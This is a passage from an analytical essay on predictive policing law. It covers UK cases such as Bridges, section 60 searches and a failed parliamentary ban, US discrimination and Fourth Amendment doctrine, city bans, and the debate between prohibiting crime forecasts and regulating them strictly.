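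The leading case on police technology is R (Bridges) v South Wales Police, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by the civil liberties group Liberty, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition and won on three grounds. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. Its data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force also breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

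The court faulted the force for never checking whether the software was biased, and Bridges did not have to prove that it was. The manufacturer's commercial secrecy was no excuse, because a public body cannot pass its equality duty on to a supplier. A force that buys a crime forecast from a company that won't disclose its algorithm is in much the same position, and it could still test the forecasts without the code.

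The rest of the judgment is harder to apply to maps. Live facial recognition scans the face of every passer-by, so it interferes with privacy in a way that a score for a hexagon does not. The equality duty controls how a force reaches a decision more than what it decides, so a force that found a racial gap in its patrols, considered it seriously and went ahead could well have complied with the duty. South Wales Police later resumed using facial recognition under revised policies.

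A resident could instead claim indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage. The force would then have to show that the practice was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing stabbings is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be over whether the patrols work and whether a less burdensome method would work as well. The weak evidence on what forecasts add to ordinary maps could matter a great deal here.

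Data protection law applies when police process information about identifiable people. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Crime records name victims and suspects, so the law covers compiling a map from them. The finished map may contain no personal data if it shows only counts for large cells. As in the EU, the law gives the most protection to people whom the police single out by name.

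### Searches without suspicion, and an attempt at a ban

British police normally need reasonable grounds to suspect a particular person before searching them. Section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 is an exception. As a peer explained in a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), it lets an inspector authorise officers, for 24 hours, to search anyone in a defined area for weapons. One ground for authorising this is a reasonable belief that serious violence may take place there.

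That is very close to what a forecast of violence is supposed to predict. No source discussed here shows an inspector relying on software for this purpose, but under the law a place-based forecast could contribute to searches of people nobody suspects of anything.

In June 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry tried to ban certain predictive technologies through New Clause 30, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. A speaker in the debate said the ban would particularly cover those relying on automated decisions, profiling and AI (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Berry argued that such tools "will always need to be built on existing, flawed police data" (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*).

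Berry's speech focused on predictions that individuals or groups will offend, and it is unclear how far the clause would have applied to maps that predict crime by place. MPs did not add the clause to the bill, which became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. The government still plans to have a national crime prediction map by 2030.

### Discrimination law in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees everyone equal protection of the laws. Since Washington v. Davis in 1976, the Supreme Court has held that a policy with unequal effects violates this guarantee only if the government had a discriminatory purpose. In 1979 the court added that officials must have chosen the policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, and that knowing about the harm is not enough.

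Statistics rarely prove a discriminatory purpose. In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), a study of Georgia's courts found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but still upheld McCleskey's death sentence, because the study did not show that anyone had discriminated in his case. A resident who showed that PredPol's boxes fell mostly on Black neighbourhoods would face the same obstacle, because the software did not use race and the city could answer that it was following crime reports.

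Some legal challenges succeed. In Floyd v. City of New York (2013), a federal judge found the city's stop-and-frisk programme unconstitutional, partly because police had targeted young Black and Hispanic men on the grounds that they appeared often in local crime data. The plaintiffs had much more evidence than a map, including testimony and millions of records of stops.

The purpose rule also complicates attempts to make forecasts fairer. The model that Mohler, Raje and colleagues tested in Indianapolis used residents' race to even out patrols. American courts examine explicit racial classifications very strictly, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. A city that adopted this adjustment might be easier to sue than one that left patrols uneven, although no court seems to have considered the question.

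For decades, federal rules allowed some discrimination claims without proof of discriminatory purpose. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most police departments. The Justice Department's regulations under Title VI also prohibited methods with an unjustified discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact. A 2001 Supreme Court decision stopped residents from suing to enforce these regulations, but the department could still do so. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations.

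Intentional discrimination remains illegal under Title VI, and some states have their own rules. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, lets residents sue state and local authorities over methods that have a discriminatory effect. A forecast that residents could challenge in Elgin, Illinois, could therefore be very hard to challenge in a state without such a law.

### How much a "high-crime area" counts

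Under the Fourth Amendment, an officer may briefly stop someone only on reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts about that person. In Illinois v. Wardlow (2000), a man ran away when police cars drove into a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. Officers caught him and found a gun. The Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may take the area into account. It ruled five to four that the area and the man's unprovoked flight together justified the stop.

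The arithmetic supports the first half of that rule. Suppose the forecast chance of an assault today is 10 percent in a flagged cell and 1 percent in an ordinary one, and 500 people pass through each. If every assault has one attacker, the chance that a given passer-by is about to commit one is 1 in 5,000 in the flagged cell and 1 in 50,000 in the other, so even a tenfold increase in risk is almost no evidence about any individual.

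The court never defined a high-crime area, and officers use the label loosely. Ben Grunwald and Jeffrey Fagan, in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (2019), examined more than two million stops in New York. Officers had described nearly every block in the city as high-crime at some point, and their descriptions were almost unrelated to crime rates. The racial make-up of an area predicted whether an officer used the label better than its crime rate did.

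This finding can support either side in the argument over forecasting. A forecast could constrain officers, because a judge could check whether the street was among the 20 highest-risk cells that day instead of taking an officer's word for it. It could also make a weak stop look scientific. If a department flags different cells every day, many streets will eventually be officially high-risk, and under Wardlow, courts may give that some weight.

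Judges have disagreed about predictive policing. In United States v. Curry (2020), a federal appeals court ruled for a man stopped by police at a housing complex in Richmond, Virginia. Officers had stopped him and others moments after hearing gunfire, though nothing connected him to the shots. In dissent, Judge Harvie Wilkinson complained that the ruling was a blow to predictive policing and to residents who needed protection. Judge Stephanie Thacker, who agreed with the majority, replied that it is doubtful such methods work and that they may be racially biased.

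### American city bans

In June 2020, Santa Cruz, where PredPol had its first field test, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police chief, Andy Mills, had already suspended the software in 2017 and supported the ban. The ordinance still lets the council approve a system if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the system will not perpetuate bias. New Orleans passed its own ban in December 2020, and Oakland did so in January 2021. These laws can change quickly. New Orleans relaxed the part of its ordinance on facial recognition in 2022, when violent crime was rising.

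In 2020, Pittsburgh's council required police to get its approval before using predictive policing, rather than banning it outright. The city had already suspended its hot spot patrol programme, whose trial provides the best evidence that such patrols reduce serious violence. Bill Peduto, then the mayor, cited concerns about racial bias.

Oakland's ban covers algorithms that forecast places or times with a high risk of crime, but exempts those that only map past crime. An analyst there can legally count last year's assaults in each grid cell and recommend patrols in the top twenty. Using a self-exciting model on the same records would be illegal, even if it picked nearly the same twenty cells. The distinction is clear enough for a court to apply, but it may make little difference to the people living in those cells.

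### The argument for prohibition

Amnesty International UK called in 2025 for a ban on predictive policing aimed at places as well as people. Liberty's *Policing by Machine* (2019) had already urged British forces to stop using both predictive maps and individual risk scores. Their general argument is that crime records reflect policing, that forecasts reproduce this distortion and lead to coercion, that audits cannot fix them, and that nobody has shown benefits large enough to justify the harm.

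The claim that crime records reflect police activity is well supported for drug possession and weakest for shootings, so the Oakland drug study alone can't justify a ban on all crime forecasts. Supporters of a ban could also argue that records are distorted because some residents are less willing to call the police, but this distortion is usually smaller and often leaves the affected neighbourhoods with too few patrols.

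If police records are distorted, a forecast based on them will be too, and so will almost any other patrol plan. A sergeant who sends a car to "the usual corners" has learned about those corners from the same calls and arrests, and an analyst with a spreadsheet uses the same database as PredPol. If residents of one area call the police less often, the sergeant, the analyst and the software will all underestimate crime there, and banning the software would not correct the error.

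Supporters of a ban can reply that software applies the error every day across a whole city and presents the result as a neutral calculation, which officers and residents may hesitate to question. In principle, an experienced analyst can also discount figures known to be wrong, but analysts in Los Angeles drew patrol zones around police buildings, so human judgement is an uncertain remedy.

Advocates of a ban can also extend it to ordinary crime maps, which would answer the objection that banning algorithms alone may change little on the street. But banning all data-driven patrols would sacrifice much more, including some real protection against violence, because patrols at known hot spots have better evidence behind them than anything else in this field.

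The Pittsburgh trial, which led to very few arrests, showed that forecasts need not lead to coercion. The National Police Chiefs' Council, responding to Amnesty in 2025, defended hot spot patrols as an effective deterrent to serious violence and a good use of limited resources. A legislature could also target coercion directly by forbidding officers to cite a forecast as a reason for a stop.

Critics have good reason to doubt that forces will keep patrols and searches separate. The Home Office wants more stop and search in knife crime hot spots, section 60 permits searches based on a location, and American courts let the area count towards suspicion. Where a force has no enforceable rule separating forecasts from searches, it's reasonable to expect that a forecast will sometimes lead to a search.

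Audits can help in some cases, so the claim that they cannot repair the problem is too strong. For shootings and stabbings, an auditor can compare the forecast with hospital data. An audit can also lead a department to give up a programme, as one did in Los Angeles. But no audit can recover an assault that nobody reported, and there is no independent street-level count of drug possession. The better argument for a ban is that police forces seldom commission audits or publish the results, so a promise of future audits gives residents little protection now.

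Even the R Street Institute accepts that the benefits of forecasting are hard to separate from those of ordinary hot spots policing. Opponents of a ban can fairly answer that most trials were too small to detect a moderate benefit, and that a ban would prevent anyone from running a better trial. Much of the disagreement is about who should have to prove their case. Amnesty and Liberty focus on residents' rights, so they expect the police to justify a tool before using it, while police leaders focus on the victims of violence and are more willing to use a promising tool before the evidence is complete.

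### Strict rules instead of a ban

Some critics of current practice favour tighter rules over a full ban. In *Technology Rules?* (2022), the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee described confusing, piecemeal law and weak oversight of police technology in England and Wales. It recommended minimum scientific standards, a compulsory public register and a national body to certify new tools. The groups at the British workshop on police AI wanted conditions on hot spot maps but a ban on predicting whether named people would reoffend.

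A ban like the one in Santa Cruz differs less in practice from strict rules than it sounds, since the council can approve a system that meets its tests. But if no one has done the research, the software stays off in Santa Cruz, whereas under the equality duty or American civil rights law a force can keep using it until a resident or regulator learns about it, gathers evidence and brings a case. That is difficult for people who don't know that a forecast sent officers to their street.
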